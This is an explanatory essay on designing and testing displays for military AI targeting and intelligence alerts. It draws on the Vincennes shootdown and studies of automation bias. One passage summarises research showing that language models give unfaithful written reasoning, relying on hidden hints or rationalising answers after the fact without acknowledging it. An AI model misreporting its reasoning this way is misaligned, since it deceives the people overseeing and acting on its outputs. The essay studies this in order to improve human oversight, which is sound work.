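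Investigators recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested adding "ascending" or "descending". This would help because someone who reads "11,000" has to remember the previous figure to know whether the aircraft is climbing or descending. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the inquiry would lead to modified displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

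The senior officers disagreed about how much the misreading mattered. Crowe doubted that it had been decisive, since the aircraft had left a partly military airfield, was approaching fast and had not answered warnings. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

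Cox (2018), a Navy historian, explains the reported descent differently in *The Fog of War*. He writes that Rogers asked about the airliner by its original track number, 4474, after the computer had reassigned that number to an American jet that was descending. The 1988 investigators ruled out a data-link mix-up involving 4131, the number they used for the airliner throughout. If Cox is right, the crew also needed a warning that 4474 now belonged to another aircraft.

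### One alert, shown twice

Suppose a targeting officer in the rear district gets an alert about the truck beside the warehouse. Her map shows a red symbol with the text "Missile launcher, 80%, 14:32". Nothing in this is false. The model did produce that label and that score, and the system did send the alert at 14:32. With the information she needs in order to judge it, the same alert might look like this:

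| Item | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| Claim | Possible missile launcher beside the warehouse |
| Source and age | Drone video, 27 minutes old |
| Independent observations | Two: the video and a foot patrol. The division summary and the allied report both repeat the video |
| Disagreement | The patrol reported a crane lorry here 40 minutes ago |
| Confidence | In this district, 9 of the last 59 alerts that staff checked were launchers |
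| Test conditions | Different: tests used overhead video of open desert; this video is oblique, in rain, among buildings |
| Alternatives | Crane lorry, drilling rig, or something missing from the model's list |
| Not observed | The rear of the vehicle; anything since 14:05; whether people are in the warehouse |
| Human review | Nobody has reviewed the video, the label or the match |

An officer who saw the bare alert might start preparing a strike. After reading the longer one, she would more likely call the patrol.

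### The mistakes each item prevents

The source and collection time stop the officer from treating an old observation as current. The bare alert gives only the time of the message. The camera recorded the truck at 14:05, and at 40 kilometres per hour it could now be 18 kilometres away. An age in minutes is also easier to use than a clock time. Cox writes that a sailor on the Vincennes failed to find Flight 655 in the published schedule, partly because of a time-zone difference. A merged record needs a separate age for each claim, so the clinic's entry might read "building seen today, military use last confirmed five years ago".

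The screen should show the number of independent observations so that the person judging doesn't mistake repetition for confirmation. Fusion software can cause this mistake by counting the same observation more than once. If the software can't trace a report to its origin, the screen should show "origin unknown" instead of adding the report to the total.

If the screen shows disagreement, a disputed estimate is less likely to look settled. On the day the Vincennes fired, the captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had judged the aircraft to be an airliner. His radar showed it climbing, and he saw no sign of the emissions a fighter would give off. Cox recounts that the captain assumed the Vincennes had a better picture and so did not send his assessment. A better screen alone would not have helped, because his assessment never reached the ship. People elsewhere on the network need a quick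 way to mark a track as disputed, and the officer who sees the mark needs to know whom to call.

Confidence figures are supposed to keep people from relying on an output too much or too little, but a bare percentage does this badly. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, asks whether an 87% probability that something is a legitimate target is enough to attack, and what the other 13% means. "9 of the last 59" helps with part of this, because it shows what the figure is based on and how short the record is. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 8% and 27%. The figure also leaves out the patrol's report, which makes a launcher even less likely. If there is no local record, the screen should show that and leave the model's 80% out of the first view.

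A single number also mixes different kinds of doubt. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review written for the US Air Force, distinguishes uncertainty about the data, about what they mean, about what will happen next and about whether an action will succeed. In the case of the truck, the image might be blurred, and the person judging might not know whether the truck is a launcher or a crane lorry, whether it will drive off, or whether a strike would stop an attack. More video could settle the first two doubts but would do little to settle the last.

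The line on test conditions stops an officer from trusting the model in one place just because it worked well in another. Software can automatically compare the sensor, camera angle, time of day and software version with the test record, but it can compare only what somebody recorded. If a model depends on tyre tracks and nobody knows it, the record will not list them as a condition. When the check finds no difference, "no known difference" is therefore a more accurate message than "conditions match".

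Showing alternatives keeps people from settling on the first label they see. One officer on the Vincennes did suggest that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody took up the idea. The Navy later developed a prototype display based on how people reason in such situations. In *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues describe support for both recognising a familiar pattern and building an explanation that accounts for the evidence. A list of alternatives helps with building an explanation, because an officer can ask how well "airliner" explains a steady climb along a civilian route. The list should always include the possibility that the object is something the model has never seen.

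The "not observed" line prevents people from treating missing information as good news. Empty areas of the map need different markings depending on whether a sensor searched the ground, trees or cloud hid it, or no sensor covered it. The contents of the line also depend on the decision. Before a strike, the officer must know whether anyone has looked for people in the warehouse, but for routing a convoy, it matters more whether the truck is blocking the road.

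The line on human review is there because the person judging might otherwise assume that somebody had checked. It should name both the reviewer and the step she reviewed, because an analyst who confirmed the coordinates hasn't necessarily confirmed the label. A headquarters could also show how long she had the image open. That would expose the half-second glance at the water tanker, but analysts might respond by leaving images open while they do something else.

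### What a "machine-generated" label tells a commander

The US geospatial agency, NGA, has put part of this last item into practice with its "machine-generated" label. Its director, Whitworth, announced the label in June 2025 and suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 US intelligence organisations to use one routinely. The label appears in a border around the product, with a matrix of the steps machines carried out. An NGA spokesperson told Breaking Defense that software fills in these details from information in the product, but could not release an image of the border or its full wording.

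A commander who sees the label at least knows that she can't assume an analyst stands behind the product, and she can ask for one, which is a real improvement on an unmarked report. The matrix matters too, because someone who notices only the words around the border could confuse an image that a person studied and software only sent out with one that software both studied and sent out. The commander has an analyst to question only in the first case.

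The label, as Whitworth described it, covers how people and machines made the product, so it doesn't show whether the product is right. A machine-generated report might be excellent if it comes from a well-tested model and an image taken that morning. In the case of the clinic, the label could be accurate even though the building was still wrongly marked as a barracks. The commander would still need the age of the record, the test conditions and the number of independent observations.

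Products without a label also carry a risk, because readers may come to assume that a person has checked them carefully, when an analyst may only have clicked "confirm" on her fortieth image of the night. Staff can also easily lose the border when they copy a detection from a labelled product onto a map. The label would be more useful as a data field that stays attached to the detection through every later merge and summary. Whitworth did not describe any test of whether readers act differently when they see the label.

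### The three-level model of transparency

Researchers on human-machine teams often organise displays around three levels, based on how people come to understand a situation. People first notice what is there, then work out what it means, and then anticipate what will happen next. Applied to software, the levels are:

1. what the system is doing and trying to achieve;
2. why it is doing this, including the reasons and constraints behind its output;
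3. what it expects to happen, and how uncertain it is.

For the truck, the first level might be "following one vehicle and comparing it with known launchers". The second might be "long tube and stabilising legs; vehicle near a suspected launch site". The third might be "likely to leave within the hour; low confidence, based on six earlier cases".

Checking a design against these levels is useful because suppliers often provide only the first, the system's current activity. An operator who sees only that cannot tell a sound conclusion from a lucky one or prepare for what comes next. In some trials, people made better decisions as designers added levels, but the National Academies note that the information on screen varied widely between studies, so it is still unclear which parts help most.

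The model suits a robot that is carrying out a plan better than it suits intelligence. For the clinic, a display could cover all three levels by showing that the system is marking a barracks, that it does so because the outline and the old record match, and that it predicts with 95% confidence that the building will stay a barracks. The officer would still not know that the record was five years old. Some researchers whom the National Academies cite would also show the raw data that the system took into account, which comes closer to solving the problem. The three levels mainly concern the system's reasoning, so a headquarters has to add where the evidence came from and what is missing from it.

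The National Academies also separate real-time display from explanation, which looks back at how the system reached its result. Their committee thinks people making fast decisions will rely mostly on the display, while explanations will help them understand the system better next time. An air-defence crew with three minutes has to make that kind of fast decision, but a planner with two days to examine a building can use both the display and explanations.

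### Four kinds of explanation and how they fail

Research reviewed by the National Academies found that explanations can increase trust even when they add no meaningful information. A poor explanation can therefore be worse than none, because it can make the operator more confident for no good reason.

#### Highlighted image regions

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the model's answer. Software can make one by hiding random parts of the image thousands of times and recording the model's score each time. If the score for "launcher" drops whenever the long tube is covered, the map marks the tube as important. This method doesn't require access to the model's internal calculations, so a unit could in principle use it on a supplier's closed system.

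A heat map shows the operator where the important pixels are, but she has to work out what the model found there. A bright patch on the front of a ship looks much the same whether the object underneath is a gun or a crane. In the husky example that Wood borrows, heat maps for two completely different labels were almost identical. A map can still expose a gross error, for instance by highlighting the tyre tracks when the label is supposed to depend on the vehicle. It works best beside an uncoloured close-up, like the one in Koch's demonstrator.

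#### Similar past examples

The system can also show the earlier images it treats as most similar to the new one, and what each object turned out to be. Analysts already reason this way, and an experienced one may see at once that the old launchers had eight wheels while this truck has six.

The model may rate two images as similar for reasons that have little to do with the vehicle, such as both showing wet roads at dusk. The closest past example can also be very unlike the new image if the training data contained nothing of this kind. And if the screen shows only past launchers, the operator gets a selection that favours the label. A fairer display would put the three closest launchers next to the three closest vehicles of other kinds, and show how close each match is and whether a person ever confirmed what the object was.

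#### What would change the answer

Another approach is to show which change would produce a different result. For example, the label might become "crane lorry" if the tube were two metres shorter, so the analyst knows what to measure. Puscas describes a related method called LIME, which makes small changes to the input, records the output and lists how much each feature contributed. She notes that it is sometimes unreliable.

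Many changes could reverse a label, and the software may pick one that could never happen in practice, such as a launcher without wheels. The change it picks also explains only the model's behaviour. If the model has learned to rely on tyre tracks, removing them will change its answer even though the vehicle is the same.

This method can be very useful for fused intelligence, provided the software removes a source together with everything derived from it. In the warehouse example, three reports based on one video raised the probability of a military site from 20% to 98%. If the software removes only one report, the probability falls to 90% and the conclusion looks robust. If it removes the video and all three reports, the probability returns to 20%, which shows the commander that the whole increase came from one video.

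#### Written reasons from a language model

A commander may find written reasons the easiest kind of explanation to believe, because they read like a briefing from their staff. Many language models generate a "chain of thought", a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. Researchers call the passage faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on.

A model's stated reasoning often leaves out what led to its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers put a hint about the answer into the question. Models frequently relied on the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. In a headquarters, the hint might be a line in an officer's request, such as "division thinks this is a launcher site". The model might agree because of that line, then justify its answer by citing a tube and stabilising legs. Work cited in *Lie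 to Me* (2026) found that reasoning is also frequently unfaithful in natural settings.

The training of these models partly explains the problem. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) notes that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero rewarded it for correct answers and proper format, without directly judging the content of its reasoning. Such text can help the model reach a correct answer without being a valid derivation of it. A model may also settle on an answer early and keep generating reasons long after, according to a 2026 finding mentioned in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*.

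*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes reasoning that the model uses in its computation from rationalisation after the fact. Reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to do the task. An analyst might therefore give somewhat more weight to a long calculation of when a convoy will arrive than to a paragraph on why a truck is a launcher, because the model could well have picked the label without writing the paragraph.

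Asking the model what influenced its answer is a weak check. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that models do not acknowledge the influence of reasoning that affected their answers. A better check is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) explains that if targeted changes reliably alter the answer, the written reasoning is more plausibly connected to it. If staff delete every mention of the tube and the model still answers "launcher", the tube was probably not the deciding reason.

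A model's written reasons can be faithful but wrong, for example if it relied on the five-year-old barracks record and reported this accurately. Much of the research also uses mathematics problems and test questions, so its failure rates may not apply to intelligence summaries. For now, a screen should present written reasons as claims to check and link each one to the image or sentence it rests on. If there is nothing to link to, the screen should show the officer that too.

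### The 2025 visual reconnaissance study

Hensoldt, a German maker of military sensors, and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB have drawn screens that combine several of these ideas. Their paper, *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), presents three invented scenarios, involving a submarine, a military camp and a divided city.

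The submarine's periscope finds three ships. Software labels two as civilian but can't classify the third, so it puts a red box around the ship and warns the officer. The screen shows the scores for the competing labels and explains that a mistake could endanger the submarine or harm civilians. The officer clicks to continue and sees a heat map for each label. The map for "military" is bright at the front of the ship. When he zooms in, he recognises a whaling harpoon and concludes that this is a fishing vessel. He orders the submarine to dive to avoid a collision.

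In a demonstration with a real photograph of such a ship, the model gave 28% to "training ship", which the paper treats as more or less civilian, and 20% to "patrol boat", a military class. The paper sensibly takes these low, close scores as a sign that a person needs to look. But the model had 20 classes, and if the scores add up to 100%, as they usually do, the other 18 share 52%. An officer who wants to know whether the ship is military needs the total for all the military classes, which could be well above 20%. The model also seems to have had no "whaling ship" class, so the warning worked only because the scores for this unfamiliar ship happened to be low.

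In the camp scenario, the software reports high confidence that it has found a group of people, but gives similar scores to "playing" and "running" and a slightly lower one to "digging". It advises the officer to get more information, and cameras then show children playing. Separate scores for the detection and the activity help the officer, because a single high score for "people approaching" could have hidden the uncertainty about what they were doing.

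The study makes a strong case for logging. The system records everything it showed the officer and every click, and new warnings at the camp blink until he acknowledges them. After a mistake, investigators could therefore establish whether the harpoon was ever on his screen. But the study's claim that logging ensures that "informed decisions were taken" is too strong. A click proves only that somebody pressed the button, and the officer may have done so to stop the blinking without reading the warning.

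In the city example, a chat-style assistant tells the operator whether a vehicle is a valid target under the rules of engagement. This design is weaker because it gives the operator a legal conclusion, while the submarine officer was given two possibilities. The authors acknowledge that outdated information could lead the assistant to make inappropriate suggestions. They don't report testing any of these screens with officers. One of the organisations behind the study makes the kind of equipment it describes.

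### Showing more without overloading people

One objection is that nobody can read nine lines for every alert. Puscas warns that explanations can overwhelm people, and that some tools may add to the workload in intense combat. Crowe likewise thought that the captain of the Vincennes needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest. The National Academies review mixed evidence on workload. At least one study found that information about uncertainty increased it, while several others found that more transparent displays did not increase the workload people felt.

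Showing the information in layers solves much of this problem. For the truck, the first layer could be a single line beside the symbol, such as "Possible launcher, 27 min old, patrol disagrees, not reviewed". One click would open the full list and the image. A third layer would hold the heat maps, test results and processing history, mainly for analysts with time to study them and for later investigations.

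Showing a short first layer before the full list can save a lot of time. Suppose 200 alerts arrive in a shift and the full list for each alert takes 40 seconds to read. Reading every list would take more than two hours. If the first layer takes five seconds to read and only 20 alerts need the full list, the total is about half an hour.

Showing information in layers is dangerous when the decisive fact isn't in the first layer. On the USS Vincennes, the airliner's altitude was readily available, but an experienced officer under pressure didn't look at it. The first layer should therefore show the facts most likely to reverse the decision, such as whether an approaching aircraft is climbing or descending, or when somebody last confirmed military use of a target building. Because these facts differ by task, a single fixed layout will leave some people without the one they need.

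A short first layer also makes blanks ambiguous. If no disagreement appears, the officer can't tell whether the software checked for one and found none, or never checked. A small "not checked" mark removes the doubt.

The person who judges can get some information before the shift. The National Academies report a view that people in demanding military settings will be too busy to evaluate an AI system's performance, and should learn about it in training, briefings and reviews. That would suit the general test record, which changes slowly, but a sudden change such as rain or a software update has to appear with the alert.

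The system can also require people to open the second layer before certain decisions. An officer who only wants to send a drone could act on the first line, while one who nominates a strike would have to open the image and the full list. If an officer has to do this 100 times a night, she will probably start clicking through without reading, so the requirement should apply only to decisions with serious consequences.

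Suppliers may still prefer to show everything, since they can then argue that the operator had the information and missed it. Puscas similarly worries that a fully transparent system could leave the operator with all the blame for an error. A headquarters can guard against this by recording who chose what to put in the first layer and why. If the date of the barracks record was three clicks away, whoever made that choice should have to explain it.

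## Testing whether explanations improve operators' judgement

The person who chose what a screen shows first can defend that choice much better if operators have already used the screen on cases with known answers. A heat map or a paragraph of reasons nearly always looks like an improvement to the people who designed it. Wood fears that explanations mostly create false confidence. A headquarters can test whether its own display does this by giving operators a mixture of right and wrong outputs and counting how many of each they accept.

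Testers have to score operators separately on the machine's correct and incorrect outputs, because a single accuracy figure can rise while operators catch fewer of the machine's errors.

### 200 outputs, with and without explanations

Suppose a unit tests a display on 200 outputs from a vehicle detector. The testers know that 160 are right and 40 are wrong. One group of operators sees each image with the detector's label, and a similar group also sees an explanation. Each operator can accept or reject each label.

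| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 150 of 160 | 156 of 160 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 30 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Correct decisions overall | 160 of 200 (80%) | 162 of 200 (81%) |
| Errors caught | 10 of 40 (25%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |

A supplier could truthfully report that explanations raised operators' accuracy from 80% to 81%, even though the operators now let through 34 of the detector's 40 errors instead of 30. Overall accuracy rises because they also accept six more of the detector's right outputs, which outnumber its errors by four to one.

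The 80% is no better than the score of someone who accepted every label without looking at the images. The operators without explanations caught ten errors but also rejected ten correct outputs, so their review did not improve overall accuracy.

The explanations are worth having for some decisions but not others. With them, operators wrongly reject six fewer outputs and wrongly accept four more, so they do more harm than good if a wrong acceptance is more than one and a half times as harmful as a wrong rejection. A unit that only sends drones to look at vehicles might reasonably want the explanations, since a wasted flight may do less harm than a missed launcher, but a unit that nominates buildings for air strikes would not.

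*From Text to Trust* (2025) calls the two failures over-reliance, the share of wrong outputs that people go along with, and under-reliance, the share of right outputs that they reject. In this example, over-reliance rises from 75% to 85% and under-reliance falls from about 6% to 2.5%. A test report needs both figures. It should not replace them with the share of rejections that were justified, which rises here from 50% to 60% simply because operators reject so few outputs.

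The same counts can show whether operators have become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones or have only become readier to accept. Signal detection theory, a method psychologists use for decisions of this kind, measures the ability to tell them apart as

d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A person who accepts right and wrong outputs equally often scores zero. Without explanations, d′ is 1.53 − 0.67 = 0.86. With them, it is 1.96 − 1.04 = 0.92. So these operators have gained almost no ability, and nearly all of the change is in their willingness to accept. The unit could have got much the same result by telling them to be less fussy.

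### Why operators' trust is a poor measure

Many trials also measure how much operators say they trust the system, which is easy to do. The aim is trust that matches the system's reliability, so trust scores need to be compared with how reliable the system is. An average of four out of five is reassuring if the system is excellent, but if it is poor, the same score means that operators trust it too much.

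*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) shows that people's trust in a machine can differ greatly from its reliability. In the experiment, participants saw eight images in quick succession, each for about two-thirds of a second and each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember which mark it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the participant could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

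The robot's advice was random, but participants were told only that it could make mistakes. When it disagreed with them, the 135 people in a university sample reversed their answer 58% of the time, and 423 people online did so 67% of the time. In those trials, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the university sample and from 65% to 41% online. Yet the online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9.

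Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedure. The participants had to work from a fading memory and never learned whether they had been right, so deferring to a machine was not foolish, whereas an analyst can usually look at the image again. Still, if the testers had relied on the ratings, they would have concluded that the robot was a capable partner.

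Operators can come to trust a system more for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. The National Academies describe a model by Lee and See in which trust comes from a good feeling, resemblance to something familiar, and an understanding of the reasoning. Operators could trust a summary just because it uses the vocabulary of an intelligence briefing, and a questionnaire usually cannot separate that from trust based on understanding.

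Recent research still has this weakness. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) tested four styles of explanation on 12 cybersecurity analysts and 12 students. It measured the accuracy of their decisions, which is useful, but it measured "trust calibration" with questionnaires about trust in automation. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied what shapes officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions. His sample, described in *AI, Trust, and the War-Room* (2025), came from the US Army and Naval War Colleges, so it is much closer to real commanders than most. Such a survey can help predict whether officers will welcome a system, but it cannot show whether they would notice when it was wrong.

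Operators can even prefer a design that helps them less. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that make people think before they go along with a machine. These reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people tended to like and trust a system less when they performed better with it. A headquarters that let its analysts vote on the display might therefore choose the one with which they catch fewer errors. It should still ask for their opinions, because they will notice practical faults such as a badly placed button.

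### Choosing the cases

Testers need cases whose true answers come from a source other than the system. If they take the answers from the system's fused picture, and that picture mislabels a clinic as a barracks, an operator who correctly rejects the label will be marked wrong. The best cases are recorded ones that somebody later checked on the ground. Staged exercises, in which the testers know where they placed the equipment, are second best.

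The errors should be ones the system really makes. For the systems described so far, these would include a launcher's track that has switched to a farm lorry, a five-year-old record with today's date, and one video that appears as three reports. Crude errors, such as a launcher in the middle of a lake, would make the operators look more careful than they are.

The cases should also include flawed explanations for right answers. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that did this. Students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. Software recommended the wrong vehicle in 17.5% of the missions where it gave advice. In some of the others, it made a small mistake in its calculations but still recommended the right vehicle. Without such cases, a participant could do well by rejecting the advice whenever anything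 looked odd. Testers can also add the reverse case, a wrong label with a convincing explanation, which matters most for a strike.

Some test images should contain a target that the machine has missed. Most experiments leave these out because they only measure how people respond to advice. An operator may become very good at judging the yellow boxes that mark the machine's detections while looking less and less at the rest of the picture, and this would count as a success in a test that only covers the boxes.

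### How many errors the test needs

In the 200-output example, the fall in errors caught from 25% to 15% could easily be due to chance. With only 40 wrong outputs in each group, the results are consistent with anything from a fall of 27 points to a rise of seven. The testers would need about 250 wrong outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 25% to 15%. If one output in five is wrong, each group would need 1,250 outputs, or 50 for each of 25 operators. The testers would need more if only a few operators took part, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

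Testing is harder when the detector is good. If it is right 97.5% of the time, 200 ordinary outputs will include only about five errors, so testers have to add more. But operators who see an error in one case in five will probably become suspicious and check more carefully than they would at work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people followed wrong advice more often when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

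Testers can run two sessions. The first would contain many errors, so that testers could compare the displays. In the second, operators would work through a long series of correct outputs before a few errors appeared without warning. The unit should expect performance in service to be more like that in the second session.

### Comparison groups

Measuring the effect of the label itself requires a third group of operators who see the image and the source data but no machine output, because the displays with and without explanations both include the label. Suppose this group identifies 20 of the 40 difficult vehicles correctly. If operators who see wrong labels for those vehicles identify only ten correctly, the labels have reduced the number of correct identifications by ten. The third group also shows whether operators who accept an error are following the machine or would have made the same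 mistake alone.

A fourth group could see explanations taken from other cases, such as a heat map from a different truck. If these operators accept as many outputs as the group that sees the real explanations, the content of the explanations probably has little effect on whether operators accept an output.

Units rarely have enough analysts for four separate groups, but the same people can work under several conditions if testers vary the order. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) used a simple version of this design with 32 analysts. Half judged one set of images before a training session and another set after it, while the other half saw the sets in the opposite order, so both untrained and trained analysts judged each image.

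In a series of trials called DASH, the US Air Force has tested software that proposes courses of action to officers who manage air battles. According to ExecutiveGov, battle managers in the first trial set a baseline by working through a combat scenario with only their existing tools. This is the right comparison because officers without the new software would usually be using the old. But if the same people always use the new tools second, any improvement may come partly from practice.

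### Time pressure

An explanation that takes 20 seconds to read may help an operator who has a minute. An operator who has ten seconds will either skip it or spend the time reading instead of looking at the image. A test without a time limit therefore shows how useful an explanation can be, but not whether operators will use it. Testers should base the time limit on the number of alerts and staff the unit expects to have, and should also try a much shorter limit to find out when performance collapses.

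Published trials vary widely in how much time they allow. Kahn and colleagues gave people seven or ten seconds to see an aircraft, Gegoff and colleagues allowed 60 seconds for a decision, and the analysts studied by Kamali and colleagues had as long as they liked. The results of one trial therefore cannot simply be applied to another. Interruptions also matter because an analyst on shift has to answer the telephone.

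Speed is often the main result that armed forces publish. Henley (2025), writing for the Air Force about the second DASH trial, reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams working without it. A U.S. Air Force account of the series describes viable options being produced in tens of seconds, a task that used to take staff minutes or tens of minutes. These are advantages in an air battle, but a battle manager with 30 times as many options also has more bad ones to reject. The figures therefore don't justify fielding a system unless someone has also counted the bad options that people accepted.

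### Recent trials with cadets and analysts

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the most relevant recent trial of wrong advice, testing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from an earlier study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn had run for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Each person had to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, half of it wrong, from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer.

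When the algorithm gave wrong advice, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of trials and the public in 18.2%, after adjustment for differences between the groups such as age and background in AI. Their scores for trust in AI were almost the same, at 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from zero to one, so a trust survey alone would not have revealed the difference.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education may explain the result, though they accept that they can't prove it. Differences in timing and skill could also explain it. The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and got only 52% of the practice aircraft right, hardly better than guessing, compared with 77% for the cadets. People who can't do a task have good reason to take advice, and a statistical adjustment may not completely remove the effect of this difference in skill.

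The researchers also counted refusals of correct advice, which they recorded in about 44% of trials in both groups, and they conclude that the cadets did no better on this measure. But the number of trials suggests that the count includes cases where the advice confirmed a person's first answer. Keeping a correct answer after hearing it confirmed is not a refusal, so the 44% probably overstates how often people turn down good advice. A headquarters can avoid this error by separately analysing the cases where the machine disagrees with the operator's first judgement.

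The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The "tested" advisers in this experiment were right no more often than the others, though the cadets' response would be sensible in ordinary life, and Kahn and colleagues see it as a sign of well-calibrated trust. A line on the screen about successful testing will therefore make operators readier to accept an output whether or not the line is true, which is a reason to be strict about who may write it.

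Neither the trial nor the study by Kamali and colleagues included explanations, but the participants in the Kamali study were working US intelligence analysts, who are very hard to recruit. They judged 40 images as real or AI-generated, attended a 30-minute session on the typical faults of generated images, and then judged 40 more. The researchers report that accuracy rose nine percentage points from 72%, mainly because the analysts recognised more real photographs as real.

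The coefficients in the study's table suggest a smaller gain. The nine points come from a statistical term that, in this design, also includes any difference in difficulty between the two sets of images. Adding up the coefficients shows that accuracy rose from 72% to 78% on one set and from 68% to 73% on the other, a gain of between five and six points. The same calculation gives a gain of about eight points on generated images and three on real ones, which reverses the reported pattern.

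The training still seems to have worked. In the study's separate signal detection analysis, d′ rose by 0.36, a clear improvement in telling the two kinds of image apart. But everyone received the training, so practice on the first 40 images may account for part of the gain. The analysts also worked without machine advice, so the study did not test whether they could resist it. The study mainly gives a headquarters reason to compare explanations with a simpler alternative, half an hour of teaching analysts what the system's errors look like.

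Months of working with a system may not make people more independent of it. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant in command exercises. They then faced an invented dilemma about whether to sacrifice soldiers or civilians. The assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, and 30 of them moved towards the option this advice favoured. The robot had about as much influence as the human. When the assistant then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again.

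The dilemma had no right answer, so Tossell and colleagues could not count errors. They also had no comparison group that reconsidered without advice, and some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. The result still gives some reason to doubt that familiarity alone will teach operators when to reject advice.

### When extra information helped and when it did not

In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, some students saw only the basic data about the two vehicles, while others also saw how the software had scored them. Among students who received recommendations, those who saw the scoring chose the right vehicle in 91% of missions, more often than those who did not. Without recommendations, the extra information made no clear difference. The researchers had expected the opposite, and the evidence for a difference between the two situations is weak, so this result needs repeating.

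The most detailed version of the display showed how each obstacle on a route had changed the score. Students trusted it more than the simpler version (2.57 against 2.14 out of five), but their choices were not significantly better. They decided about four seconds faster with it, probably because its symbols were easy to read.

The map showed the obstacles, so these students could see when the software had left one out. They also learned after every mission whether they had been right. An analyst who sees a heat map over a blurred truck has no such way to check the software and does not learn afterwards whether their judgement was right.

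Older experiments gave mixed results. Mercado and colleagues tested the three-level model of transparency in 2016, and the National Academies quote their figures. When the display showed the system's reasoning as well as its plan, people accepted good advice 11% more often and rejected bad advice 12% more often. When it also showed uncertainty, correct rejections rose by another 14%, but correct acceptances by only 2%. This last gain is valuable because it came mostly from catching errors, and it suggests that a unit with room for only one more item on the screen should try showing what the system is unsure of.

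Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found the reverse on three datasets, using an AI about as accurate as the people it was helping. People did better with the AI's help, but explanations did not improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong, as in the 200-output example.

Bansal and colleagues also noticed that the earlier, more encouraging studies had found that explanations improved results only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the people and the best team. If an AI is right 95% of the time and a person working alone is right 70% of the time, anything that makes her accept more of its outputs will raise her score, including a meaningless explanation or an order to hurry. To show that explanations improve judgement, a trial has to count how many of the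 AI's errors people catch.

A meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* summarises, combined 89 experiments on transparency. It found benefits for error rates, speed and understanding of the situation, but also a possible increase in over-reliance when the system was wrong. These findings are compatible because, if a system is usually right, a display that encourages operators to agree with it will reduce errors overall, even though they will miss more of the system's mistakes.

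Written analysis from a language model may have very little effect on people's judgement. *From Text to Trust* reports an experiment in which people given an AI model's advice predicted incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. Adding a language model's analysis made no significant difference to their accuracy or their reliance on the AI. This doesn't prove that such text would be harmless in a headquarters, because working with intelligence reports is a very different task.

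Across the trials, the evidence is stronger for information that the operator can compare with something else, such as a map, an original image or a known limit of the system, than for explanations that only describe the machine's reasoning. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that reached a similar conclusion. It found that the best protection against automation bias was to get people to assess an output critically and verify it independently, and that explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust.

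Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that force people to think. These helped some people much more than others, and those who benefited most were mainly people who enjoy mental effort. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Either might work for an analyst with 20 buildings to examine in a day, but an air-defence crew may not have time.

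### How far student and online samples carry over

Nearly all the detailed evidence on explanations comes from students and people recruited online. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives a good reason to be careful with that evidence. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and gave them problems they had no stake in. Studies in which experts did tasks from their own jobs found much weaker evidence of bias, or none.

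An effect measured in an online sample will probably differ in size in a headquarters. An online worker who is paid by the task gains nothing by zooming in on an image, whereas an analyst knows that somebody may act on her answer. It would be wrong to predict from the 67% reversal rate in the robot experiment that analysts will abandon two-thirds of their judgements.

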